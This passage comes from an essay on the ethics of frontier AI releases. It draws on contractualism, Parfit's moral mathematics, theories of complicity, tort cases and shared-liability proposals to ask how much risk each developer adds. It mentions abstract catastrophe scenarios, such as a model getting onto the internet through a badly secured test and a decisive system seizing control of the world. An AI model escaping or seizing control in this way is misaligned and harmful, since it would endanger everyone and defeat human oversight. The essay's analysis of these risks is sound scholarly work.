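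The ex post view distinguishes them. With independent risks, there will certainly be victims, so their complaints count in full and probably rule out the release. With one shared risk, there will probably be no victims, so the harm isn't foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, and he allows ex post contractualists to discount the complaints. The probability of catastrophe is only 9.5% after 100 releases, and it would take about 3,000 to reach 95%. Ex post contractualism, which many consider too strict about risks like falling aeroplane parts, may therefore be fairly lenient about the risk of human extinction.

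Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle that we should decide as we would with full information doesn't help either. A developer with all the facts would release a harmless model and withhold a fatal one, but it can't know in advance which kind it has.

One moral advantage of a shared risk is that nobody survives to enjoy benefits whose pursuit killed other people. But contractualists have trouble accounting for the loss of humanity's future, because they consider only objections that individuals could make on their own behalf. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only the part of morality concerning what people owe one another, so he could still say that extinction would be terrible for other reasons.

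Future people have especially weak claims on the ex ante view. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* compares donating to a malaria charity with donating to prevent extinction. It argues that each particular future person has an extremely weak claim to help, because that person is extremely unlikely ever to exist, and concludes that contractualists should favour the malaria charity. By the same reasoning, a developer would mostly have to justify its releases to people who are already alive.

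However, the essay is about whom to help, and a developer that endangers people may need a stronger justification than a donor who fails to save them. The problem would also be different if people survived the disaster, because somebody would probably be living in 2100 with whatever diseases or damaged institutions AI had left behind. An ex post contractualist can give that person's complaint its full weight, even though nobody knows today who it will be.

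### When some people gain much less

The table assumes that everyone receives the same benefits. If some people instead get only 0.2 units from each release, they expect to lose 0.8 units each time and 77 units over the full series. The Pareto principle then no longer applies, so contractualists have to compare the strongest complaints on each side.

If everyone else expects to gain half a unit from a release, the people who lose 0.8 units have the stronger complaint and can reject it. But if a few heavy users would each receive benefits worth five units, each of them would lose about four units in expectation if the release were forbidden. However few they were, their complaint would then be the strongest and would outweigh those of billions of others.

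Frick's reasoning about the miners has an even stranger implication. Suppose a release would certainly save one known patient, perhaps by designing a drug, but would expose everybody else to a 0.1% risk of death. The patient would certainly die without it, so a simple comparison of ex ante complaints favours the release, even though it would be expected to kill eight million people. Contractualists could reply that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue someone, and Frick could again appeal to people's overall well-being, but both replies rely on more than a comparison of individual prospects.

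### Compensation for people whom useful activities harm

Endörfer asks what society would owe Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets nothing from air travel, if he lost an arm to falling debris. Kumar thinks air travel is justifiable partly because Jeb would have a claim to compensation. Endörfer agrees that Jeb should have one, but argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why.

Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. Since his risk was one in a million, a promise to pay him that sum if he were injured was worth 50 cents to him beforehand. A person who cared only about expected value would prefer a dollar in advance. Endörfer's callousness objection is that if the airlines paid everyone under the flight paths that dollar, they could tell Jeb after the accident that he had already received everything they owed him.

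A defender of the ex ante view might say that other people would still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer replies that if this help were as generous as full compensation, defenders of the ex post view could appeal to it too, and their view would no longer forbid air travel. If the help covered only emergency care, it would leave Jeb far worse off than he needed to be.

The defender could also point out that most people dislike risk and would choose the insurance over a dollar. Endörfer answers that a larger advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. This answer is weaker, because paying ten million people $10,000 each would cost $100 billion, while compensating ten victims would cost about $5 million. Endörfer says that contractualists may consider only what each contributor pays, which could be small if enough people shared the cost. But even if 100 million passengers shared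 it, each would have to pay $1,000, and they could reasonably object when compensating the victims would cost them five cents each.

Compensation makes the ex post view much less strict. If Jeb recovers everything he lost, his complaint no longer outweighs the travellers', and air travel can go ahead. An AI developer could similarly justify some releases by guaranteeing to repay any financial losses in full. This does not settle whether the law would make the developer pay.

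Endörfer limits what compensation can justify. The people who have to pay it can object if the cost is excessive. People can also reject some kinds of conduct whatever the compensation, so someone who fires a gun at a stranger's legs cannot make that acceptable by paying afterwards.

No payment can make up for a death. Where deaths are foreseeable, Endörfer would generally permit an activity only if forbidding it would lead to more deaths or more harms of similar gravity. Ambulances could speed, for example, if their speeding were expected to kill one person but save two. He accepts that this standard is demanding, and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over people's homes.

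By this standard, a developer that expected a model to cause some deaths would have to show that the model would probably prevent more, for instance by speeding up medical research. Saving office workers time would not be enough, however many of them used the model. The standard gives much less guidance about a catastrophe that will probably never happen, since Endörfer leaves open how far contractualists should discount complaints about harms that are not foreseeable.

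## The view that each developer answers for what all do together

A rule covering every developer could limit the total risk from AI, but each developer controls only its own releases. All developers' releases together could put people in grave danger even if each release adds almost nothing to that danger. Every developer could then truthfully say that it made little difference, but on the collective view this would not excuse any of them.

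The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) laid the groundwork for this view in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Two of these mistakes are dividing a group's effect into equal shares and judging an act only by what it does on its own. He also warned against ignoring very small chances, which bears on how much risk one more release adds.

### Why equal shares mislead

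Parfit shows that dividing responsibility for a joint harm equally among those who caused it can give the wrong answer. Glover divided it this way in his example of bandits who stole villagers' beans. If five companies' models together caused a disaster, it would be natural to do the same and hold each company responsible for a fifth of it.

Suppose four people are about to save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, joining counts as saving 20 lives, so on this view the fifth person should join. But the other four will save the miners anyway, so joining would save no one and leave the ten to die. Now suppose that the rescue needs all four, and that one of them could leave and save fifty people by herself. Her equal share of the rescue is only 25 lives, so on this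 view she should leave, even though all hundred miners would then die.

Parfit concludes that a person should ask how many more people will live or die because of what she does. For an AI company, the answer can be far from an equal share of the total harm. If a cyberattack requires two companies' models, either company could prevent it by withholding its own, so each is responsible for the whole attack rather than half of it. If either model alone would be enough, neither company makes a difference by withholding its own.

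Parfit rejects that excuse, though it looks complete. He imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Given the other's shot, neither gunman leaves the man worse off, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit holds that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

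He defines the group as the smallest set of people such that the victim would have lived if all of them had acted differently. Here the group is the two gunmen. The victim would also have lived if the gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not in the group because a change by the gunmen alone would have been enough.

A careful developer might try to exclude itself from the group by appealing to another of Parfit's cases. X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that also kills the man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do this, and that X alone is the murderer. The developer could say that its reckless rivals have already doomed the world, and that its own release merely does some good in the meantime. But Y escapes blame because he would have left the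 man alone if X had not poisoned him. An AI company that would have released its model anyway, for the revenue, doesn't have that excuse. An AI catastrophe is also less certain than the man's death from the poison.

### The harmless torturers

In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

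Parfit considers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. One is that each adds a tiny amount of pain to the suffering of a thousand people, which comes to a large total. The other is that each knowingly belongs to a group that inflicts great suffering. In 1984 he preferred the second explanation, because it also works for people who think that a pain nobody can notice is not a pain.

AI companies could end up in a similar position. In October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six companies referred to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues warn that if one company defects, many others could respond by lowering their safeguards at the same time. Each change might be nearly harmless by itself, like one torturer's press of the button.

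Often, though, there is a serious objection to a release without appealing to the group, because even a tiny chance of killing everyone amounts to many expected deaths. Parfit makes the same point about fishermen who overfish a lake. Each reduces any one other fisherman's catch only trivially, but he reduces their combined catch by much more than he gains. The appeal to a group matters most when a release adds nothing to the total risk.

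### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit (1988) later withdrew the appeal to groups, writing in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* that "the mistake was mine". He now held that the two gunmen act wrongly together but that neither does so individually, if the question is what each should have done given all the facts. Blame is a separate matter, and a gunman who meant to kill and knew nothing of the other is as guilty as any murderer. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because agreeing made the other more likely to fire.

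Parfit owed much of this to Frank Jackson's essay *Group Morality* (1987). Jackson observed that a group can have an option that none of its members has. Two AI companies could together keep a dangerous capability off the market, though neither could do it alone. So they may act wrongly together even if each does the best it can given what the other is doing.

This account fits rival companies well because it doesn't require them to share a plan. But under it, each developer answers for very little. Parfit thought that only individuals can deserve blame, so an industry could do something terrible without anyone in it being at fault. That would still be a good reason for a government to regulate the industry, since a government can change what all the companies do.

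Parfit also had a new objection to relying on the group. In his example, a torturer's innocent nephew visits on a holiday and is offered a turn on the machines, which are already half primed. His uncle says that lightning primed them and that no torturer is working that day. Parfit couldn't see why it would matter, to the victims or to the morality of pressing the button, whether lightning or other torturers had primed the machines. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds to an existing danger should worry just as much about its addition whether the danger comes from rivals or from nature.

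The draft still gives developers a reason to hold back in some cases. Parfit compares outcomes to a landscape in which better outcomes are on higher ground. Suppose two companies have both released a dangerous model, and the danger would be just as great if only one had. They are in a flat valley. Holding back alone would have made no difference, but it would have helped if the other company had held back too. Parfit thinks even the slightest chance that the other will hold back is a reason to do so. But if holding back alone would make matters worse, the companies are on a low peak, and each is right to release its model unless it can expect the other to hold back.

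If one more model makes no difference, the industry is in a flat valley, and that alone is a weak reason to release anything. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone implies that the industry is on a low peak. Parfit notes that even a small loss from holding back turns a valley into a peak, so a developer could point to the benefits its customers would lose. It would have to show that those benefits outweigh the chance that other developers would also hold back if it did.

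Parfit denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. Two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that a lone murderer would. The most careful developer may deserve less blame than the most reckless, but this depends on its motives and what it had reason to believe, not on the number of companies involved.

### Companies that share no plan

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that intentionally taking part in what others do makes a person accountable for it, however little difference he makes. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an airman would be morally defective if he didn't care what had happened because he hadn't changed the number of deaths. He ought to feel regret, examine his own conduct and perhaps work for peace.

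Unlike the airmen, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no common plan, and each would probably be glad to see the others fall behind. Kutz's principle applies much better within a company, where engineers, testers and managers all intend to help release the same model. Under the principle, an employee may be more responsible for what the company does than the company is for what it and its rivals do together.

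Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, starts from Kutz's principle but argues for expanding it. Francis proposes "quasi-participatory" accountability, under which people can be accountable for a group's effects without coordinating, if they identify with what the group does and see themselves as taking part. This would cover some AI executives. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has said that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they would happen with or without him, and then decided, "I'd rather be a participant."

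But it would be odd if admitting this made Musk more accountable. A company that released the same models but denied being in a race would then have less to answer for, and a careful company that spoke openly about the race could have more to answer for than a reckless one that kept quiet.

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren avoid the problem by leaving intentions out of their account. They hold that anyone who adds to whatever causes the harm takes part in causing it, provided enough others add to it too. Each AI release would count as such a contribution because it adds to the supply of dangerous capabilities.

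*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) objects that this view holds too many people responsible. Suppose villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and a passer-by jumps in to save him. Her body raises the water level by an amount too small to matter. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, she shares responsibility for the flooding with the villains, which is surely wrong. A developer that releases a hacking model to help companies repair their software might compare itself to this rescuer. The comparison works only if the release could not make any attack worse, which is unlikely for a powerful model.

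Nefsky has a more general objection to explanations based on taking part. Suppose thousands of people could each pour a pint of water into a cart for thousands of thirsty men. One of the people with water asks why she should bother, since her pint gives each man only a drop. Telling her to do her part assumes that a pint helps, which is what she doubts. If doing her part only means showing concern, she could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. Similarly, if a developer only has to dissociate itself from the race, it could sign an open letter and still release its model.

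Katz doubts that buying a product amounts to joining a group, and argues instead that a purchase can causally contribute to a harm even when other purchases would have been enough to bring it about. By the same reasoning, if criminals use one company's model in an attack, that model contributed to the attack even if another would have served them as well. A company whose safeguards stopped the criminals from using its model did not contribute.

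### Helping to cause a harm that is not yet certain

Nefsky's own answer is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress towards an outcome from those that are superfluous. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the conditions for helping. At the time of the act, it must be possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in that way, and also possible that it will occur at least partly because enough people do.

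Asker illustrates the limits with passengers bailing out a leaking ship. If infallible pumps are about to start, a passenger's bucket may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is superfluous because the ship was never going to sink. Without the pumps, each bucket could help, even if no single bucket determines whether the ship sinks.

Nefsky's account applies well to AI companies because it requires no plan or special intention. As long as a catastrophe is still avoidable and the number of dangerous releases may affect whether it happens, each release could help to cause it, and each decision to hold back could help to prevent it. On this account, a company also cannot defend itself by claiming both that a careful developer can improve the future and that its own contribution is superfluous, because the first claim implies that the catastrophe is not already settled.

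Once the harm is inevitable, this kind of reason disappears. For Nefsky, explaining why someone like George the chemist should still refuse to take part is a different problem. In *Participation and Degrees*, Wieland describes people who are paid to push a boulder that would kill a crowd if enough of them pushed. There may already be enough people pushing, there may never be enough, or it may still be uncertain. According to Nefsky, on Wieland's revised view each person's reason to refuse gets stronger as it becomes more certain that the group will kill the crowd.

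The two accounts therefore differ most over a company that joins a race it believes is already lost. Such a company is most blameworthy on Wieland's account, while on Nefsky's it has no reason to stay out that comes from helping to prevent the disaster. Wieland's view better explains why profiting from a disaster that is certain to happen seems disgraceful. Nefsky's is more useful to a developer deciding what to do, since it directs attention to disasters that somebody could still prevent.

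Asker argues that the helping account fails by Nefsky's own standards, one of which is that the reason it gives must be strong enough that a little pleasure or convenience doesn't outweigh it. This weakness matters for AI because the benefits of a release can be large. Knowing that a release could help to cause a disaster doesn't tell a developer how strong its reason to hold back is. The most careful and the most reckless releases may both meet the account's conditions, and to tell them apart a developer has to estimate how likely and how large each contribution is.

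### Responsibility through a common structure

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young argues that many injustices are structural, arising when large numbers of people and organisations follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary goals. The harsh conditions in clothing factories, for instance, depend on shoppers, retailers, factory owners and governments. Young thinks all of them share a responsibility to change the system, though she distinguishes this from blame for the past. How much each should do depends on its power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others.

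Young's account fits the AI industry better than Kutz's because it doesn't require a common plan. Investors want growth, customers want the strongest model, governments want their own country to lead, and each company's releases put pressure on the others. Young would expect a great deal from a leading developer, because it has power over this system and profits from it. A careful market leader might have to do more than a reckless company with little influence.

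Young still applies ordinary blame and legal liability to those who do wrong, including a reckless company. A better objection to using the structure as an excuse is that a frontier developer belongs to a small group of companies and could choose to build something else. By contrast, *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* discusses people who contribute to climate change by driving or using energy, which they can't avoid while remaining active members of society.

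### What each developer would owe

Saeri and colleagues define responsibility for AI risks by asking who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. Frontier developers plausibly meet all three criteria, but this doesn't determine how much each should do when the others do nothing.

Suppose that five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that the most people could tolerate is five points in total. Assume that the risks simply add up and that nobody changes course in response to anybody else. A fair share of restraint would be for each developer to cut its risk to one point. If only two are willing, the results are:

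| What happens | Risk from each careful developer | Risk from each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts risk | 2 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| The two careful developers do their fair share | 1 point | 2 points | 8 points |
| The two careful developers stop completely | 0 | 2 points | 6 points |
| A binding agreement covers all five | 1 point | 1 point | 5 points |

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued that people need not do more than their fair share of good, even when others do less. This seems reasonable when the task is to relieve poverty, since otherwise generous people would have to give more because others are selfish. It seems much less reasonable in an emergency. If two strangers come across two drowning children and one walks away, the other should pull out both if she can.

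A developer that could prevent a catastrophe by stopping altogether would be in the second stranger's position, and complaining about fairness would be a poor excuse. But in the example, the careful developers can't prevent it, because the total would stay above the limit even if both stopped. Only an agreement reaches five points, and under it each developer would give up much less than by stopping.

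Parfit's earlier work supports a duty to seek such an agreement. In *Reasons and Persons*, he says that someone who has done the best he could alone may still have failed to do what he ought. If he could have persuaded his group to do better, he should have done so.

### Advocacy by a company that keeps deploying

On this reasoning, a developer could meet part of its duty by campaigning for regulation while continuing to release models. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made a similar argument about climate change in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He found no convincing principle that forbids driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He thought people should instead press governments to act, since only governments could solve the problem.

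A frontier developer may be unusually good at this because, as Carlsmith noted, it can share credible evidence of danger. Politicians may also take a warning more seriously from a company that will lose money if they act on it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly paired its exception for cases where rivals are careless with a promise to press for regulation.

The obvious objection is that a company gives up too little by doing this. Few people would accept that a factory owner had done his part if he called for cleaner rivers while pouring waste into one. A company can spend a few million dollars lobbying for controls on its models while earning billions from them, and it keeps the billions if the lobbying fails. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether the company wants a strict law or just the reputation of having asked for one.

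The Sunday driver is also a poor analogy for a frontier developer, because there are more than a billion cars but only a handful of frontier developers. A single company's contribution is therefore unlikely to be negligible.

Advocacy can excuse a developer for not stopping completely, if stopping would achieve little and would lose the company its influence. But it doesn't excuse doing less than its fair share, because the developer could cut its own risk from two points to one and campaign for the agreement at the same time. The advocacy would be more convincing if the company gave something up for it, for instance by supporting laws that would delay its own products, publishing evidence against them, or promising restraint that takes effect when rivals agree to the same.

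### Small contributions in court

Courts have long dealt with defendants who say that their part made no difference. Normally a claimant must show that she would probably have escaped the harm if the defendant had behaved properly. In a Minnesota case of 1920, a railway's fire merged with another and burned a man's property. The court upheld the railway's liability because its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have caused it. This is close to Parfit's case of the two gunmen.

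British courts relaxed the test in another way in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Scientists could not show whose fibres had caused the cancer, so every employer would have escaped liability under the normal test. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk.

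In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma later the same year. A victim can now recover the full sum from any one responsible employer, who may then seek contributions from the others. Equal or proportionate shares would have left victims without full compensation whenever an employer had gone bankrupt.

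A court could perhaps extend this reasoning to an attack carried out with one of several companies' models, if nobody could establish which. But the Lords were dealing with missing evidence, and did not hold that an employer must pay when its asbestos is known to have made no difference. In a 1988 case about a premature baby's blindness, they had also refused to hold a hospital liable merely because its error had added one more possible cause to several of different kinds. And *Fairchild* applies only to employers who broke a duty of care, so it doesn't make careful employers liable along with reckless ones.

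A company can breach its duty of care even if it takes the same precautions as its rivals. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard could not defend itself by saying that its competitors had skipped it too. Kierans and colleagues add that nuclear operators can be liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, which suggests a similar rule for developers whose models criminals steal or misuse.

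The court judgment closest to the collective view went against a government. The environmental foundation Urgenda won an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld it in December 2019. The state had argued that Dutch emissions, about half a percent of the world's, were too small to matter. The court replied that each country is responsible for its own part, that other countries' failures do not excuse it, and that every reduction leaves more of the world's carbon budget, the amount people can still emit without dangerous warming.

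The court ordered the Netherlands to do only its minimum fair share, not to make up for other countries. It could order this partly because climate scientists and governments broadly agreed on how much developed countries needed to cut, and because the state had a duty to protect its residents' human rights. AI companies have no agreed total to divide, and a private company doesn't have all the duties of a state. The judgment is still good evidence that a court can reject the argument from small shares without proof that one party's restraint would prevent any particular death.

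### Making AI companies cover one another's losses

No single developer could pay for a large catastrophe. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's valuation would cover about 6% of that. A company that can't pay for the worst outcomes has too little financial reason to prevent them, and the victims bear any loss it can't cover.

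Friedman proposes that if one frontier company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the others should jointly cover the remainder, with riskier companies paying more. Suppose the damage is $500 billion and the responsible company can pay $100 billion. If its three rivals had risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, they would pay $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion. American nuclear operators already have a version of this. According to Kierans and colleagues, a 1957 law capped their liability at the available insurance, and since 1975 the operators of other reactors have had to contribute when an accident exceeds one plant's cover.

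The scheme would work without a common plan among the companies, but it would give them a reason to make one. Each would want its rivals to be safe, so they might share safety techniques, agree on outside audits or set up a joint insurer that charged careless members more. Friedman suggests a specific exemption from competition law to remove doubts about whether such agreements are legal.

A company might take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's main remedy is to make the company exhaust its own funds first, although he would consider exceptions if its collapse would hand its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. He also points out that the public already bears the losses that a company can't pay, and unlike rival developers, the public can do little to supervise it. But the scheme would take effect only if a court first found the responsible company liable.

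Its treatment of careful companies depends on how the risk scores work. Friedman suggests a formula based on such things as computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small one with almost none. The formula could avoid this by also taking account of safeguards, but those are much harder for an outsider to measure.

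## Does one more deployment really add little?

Most of the views described so far depend on how much danger a single release adds. A developer who says that its release adds little may mean that the model has only a tiny chance of causing a disaster, or that the disaster would probably happen without it. These claims need different evidence. Even a tiny chance of a large enough disaster can be a good reason not to release a model, but a release that only duplicates an existing danger may add none.

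### Small chances of large harms

Parfit thought people were wrong to ignore a very small chance when an act might affect a great many people, or when they take the same chance many times. In one of his examples, engineers ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a nuclear reactor component will fail disastrously on any given day. If ten reactors each had a thousand such components, the engineers would take that chance 10,000 times a day, or a million times in 100 days. If the failures were independent, the probability of at least one disaster in that time would be about 63%.

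AI developers also take small risks repeatedly, because each use of a model is another chance for something to go wrong. If a model answered a billion requests a day, and one answer in a trillion helped somebody do something terrible, this would happen about once every three years.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that even an act that will probably change nothing usually carries its proportional share of the expected harm. He imagines a shopper who wonders whether buying one chicken causes any more chickens to suffer on factory farms. The butcher doesn't notice a single sale, but he orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who doesn't know how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference, and if she does, 25 more chickens will suffer. Her purchase therefore causes one chicken's worth of suffering in expectation. The size of the crate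 doesn't matter, because if the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, the expected effect of one purchase is

(1/T) × T = 1.

The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose that a country's computer defences will hold until attackers have ten models with a certain skill, and will then fail in a way that kills 1,000 people. If a company has no idea how many of these models attackers already have, from zero to nine, it should assume that its own release has about a one-in-ten chance of being the tenth, which means about 100 expected deaths. If the benefits of all ten releases would not justify 1,000 deaths, a tenth of those benefits does not justify 100 expected deaths.

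Kagan adds a correction that matters more for AI than in the chicken example. A purchase makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two even if any one of them had stayed at home. That includes the fiftieth customer, whose purchase prompted the second order, because the next customer would have prompted it instead. The chance that a purchase makes a difference is still 1 in 25, so the shopper's expected effect is the same.

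If a company's release completes a dangerous set of tools that a rival would have completed anyway, the release may likewise make no lasting difference. It can still add risk in the meantime, because the rival may take months, whereas the butcher's next customer arrives within minutes. If the full set creates a 4% chance of disaster each year and the rival would have completed it three months later, the release adds about one percentage point of risk. Defenders also lose three months of preparation.

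Kagan denies that acts which together do great harm could each make no difference. He tests this on a version of Parfit's torturers, with one victim and a thousand switches. Suppose the victim never notices any change from one switch to the next. The victim says he is in no pain before anyone touches the machine, so he must say the same after one switch, after two, and so on up to a thousand. But after a thousand switches he is in agony, so at least one switch must have made a difference he could feel.

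If a series of releases raises the probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 10%, the increases from each release must add up to nine percentage points, so they can't all be zero.

### Buffers between an act and its effects

Kagan accepts one exception to his argument. If the shopper knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, she would know that her purchase made no difference. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people are often in a similar position, because they know enough about how a market works to tell that their chance of affecting it is far below the average.

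In his main example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 for the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should cause Richard to print about one more on average. That would require about a 1 in 5,000 chance that the purchase triggers the extra 5,000 shirts. The real chance is close to zero, since Richard's sales never come near 18,000.

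The unsold shirts are a buffer, which absorbs small changes in demand. Budolfson thinks most supply chains have buffers, such as the meat that supermarkets can't sell and pass on to dog food makers. A buffer can be small as long as it is reliable. He compares a shopper to a voter in a large election where one candidate is known to have a comfortable lead. The chance that one vote decides the result depends much more on the size of the lead than on the number of voters.

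The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) that the buffer argument may also count against collective action. If a buffer is too large for all potential boycotters to exhaust together, the boycott is pointless for the group as well as for each member, so there is no conflict between what one person should do and what they should all do. An AI company likewise could not consistently say that all the releases together are dangerous and that a buffer will absorb any number of them.

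Society does have something like buffers against the misuse of AI, such as strong computer security and checks by companies that make DNA to order. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, includes these under "societal resilience". Under the framework, a release is unacceptable when it creates more danger than society can absorb.

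But Richard's buffer is much more dependable than society's. He prints new shirts every month, so last month's sales don't use up any of this month's supply. AI releases accumulate, particularly when developers publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Each release may therefore use up some of the remaining resilience unless defences improve at the same pace. Richard's customers also know how many shirts he has sold over the years, while nobody has a comparable record of how close society is to being overwhelmed. A developer who knows there is a buffer, but not how much is left, is little better informed than Kagan's shopper.

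### One driver's emissions and one company's models

Philosophers have had a similar dispute over climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong defended going for a Sunday drive for fun by arguing that global warming will happen whether or not any one person does so. Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, calls people who hold that one person's emissions do no harm "individual denialists". He argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm, even if they turn out to hurt nobody.

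In *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, Bakshi objects that Broome's argument implies that too many acts are wrong, and that it is hard to reconcile with Broome's defence of carbon offsetting (paying to cancel out one's own emissions). Cullity (2019), in *Climate Harms*, also doubts the strength of arguments from the expected harm one person does, and thinks it better to start from the harm that emitters do collectively. In a manuscript on the subject, Budolfson disagrees with both Broome and Sinnott-Armstrong and defends the familiar idea that people don't have to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile.

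Frontier developers can't take much comfort from this dispute, because it concerns very small contributions. Even someone living in a country with some of the highest energy use emits only about one two-billionth of the world's carbon dioxide in a year. Bakshi points out that people who see nothing wrong with small emissions still condemn acts that produce enormous ones. There are too few frontier developers for each one's share of the risk to be that small. If ten developers together created a 10% chance of catastrophe and contributed equally, each would add one percentage point.

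### Three developers and three different totals

The effect of one more developer on the total risk depends on how its risk combines with those of its rivals, because risks don't always simply add.

Suppose that three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. The third developer adds about 0.98 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only one.

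A race to build a decisive system gives a very different result. Suppose that each developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to settle humanity's future, that the first such system does so, and that 90% of these systems are unsafe. With one developer, the risk is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, so the risk is 86.4%. With three, that chance is 99.2% and the risk is 89.28%, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points.

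Each of the three companies could truthfully claim to add just 2.88 points, because if any one of them dropped out, the risk would fall only to 86.4%. Their claims would add up to 8.64 points, but the total risk is over 89%, so more than 80 points would be missing from everyone's figures. Each company adds so little because if it stopped, another would probably build the decisive system instead, and that system would be just as likely to be unsafe.

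An increase of 2.88 percentage points is small only relative to such a high total risk. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that increase would amount to about 230 million expected deaths. The increase is small because everyone's systems are so dangerous, so a developer can't cite this example to show that its own model is fairly safe.

In the third case, all the developers use similar methods, and their models share one hidden flaw. If there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists, and any model that has it will cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1% whether there is one developer or three, so later entrants add no risk. They do add some if the flaw doesn't always cause a catastrophe. For example, there might be a 2% chance that the flaw exists, and each flawed model might have a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe.

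| How the risks combine | One developer | Two | Three | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 1% | 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| A race in which the first decisive system settles the outcome | 72% | 86.4% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| A shared flaw that always shows itself | 1% | 1% | 1% | None |
| A shared flaw that each model reveals half the time | 1% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 0.25 points |

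It is reasonable to treat risks as independent for accidents caused by a company's own mistakes, such as a badly secured test that lets a model onto the internet. The race model fits a system that could seize control of the world or stop anyone else from building a rival. It makes little sense for ordinary cyberattacks, since one attack doesn't prevent the next. Assuming a shared flaw is most plausible for weaknesses in methods the whole industry uses. Real dangers usually combine these patterns, so a developer that picks the assumption most favourable to itself could understate its added risk many times over.

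When models share a flaw, the third developer's entry can increase the number of people harmed by a failure without making the failure more likely. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, one flaw can make them fail together, and a fix helps only users who install it. A hospital that keeps a second company's model as a backup would gain little from it if both models failed on the same day.

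An earlier safe release does not always show that a later one is safe. If a flaw would appear immediately, a developer can be reassured by the fact that its rivals' models have caused no catastrophe. It should be much less reassured if the flaw appears only in more capable systems, because its next model might be the first one capable enough to have the flaw.

### When another model makes a safeguard redundant

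The argument that a release adds nothing is most plausible for misuse, where a rival's model may already offer attackers the same help. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for a company to weaken its safeguards without raising the risk of misuse, even if the two models are equally capable.

Attackers would have to know that the rival's model can help them. They may not know this, because companies do not always publicise dangerous capabilities, and someone planning an attack might try the most famous product. Attackers would also have to be able to switch to the rival's model easily. They probably can in most cases, but moving from a company's website to an open model can be difficult, because the user may have to find enough computing power and set the model up.

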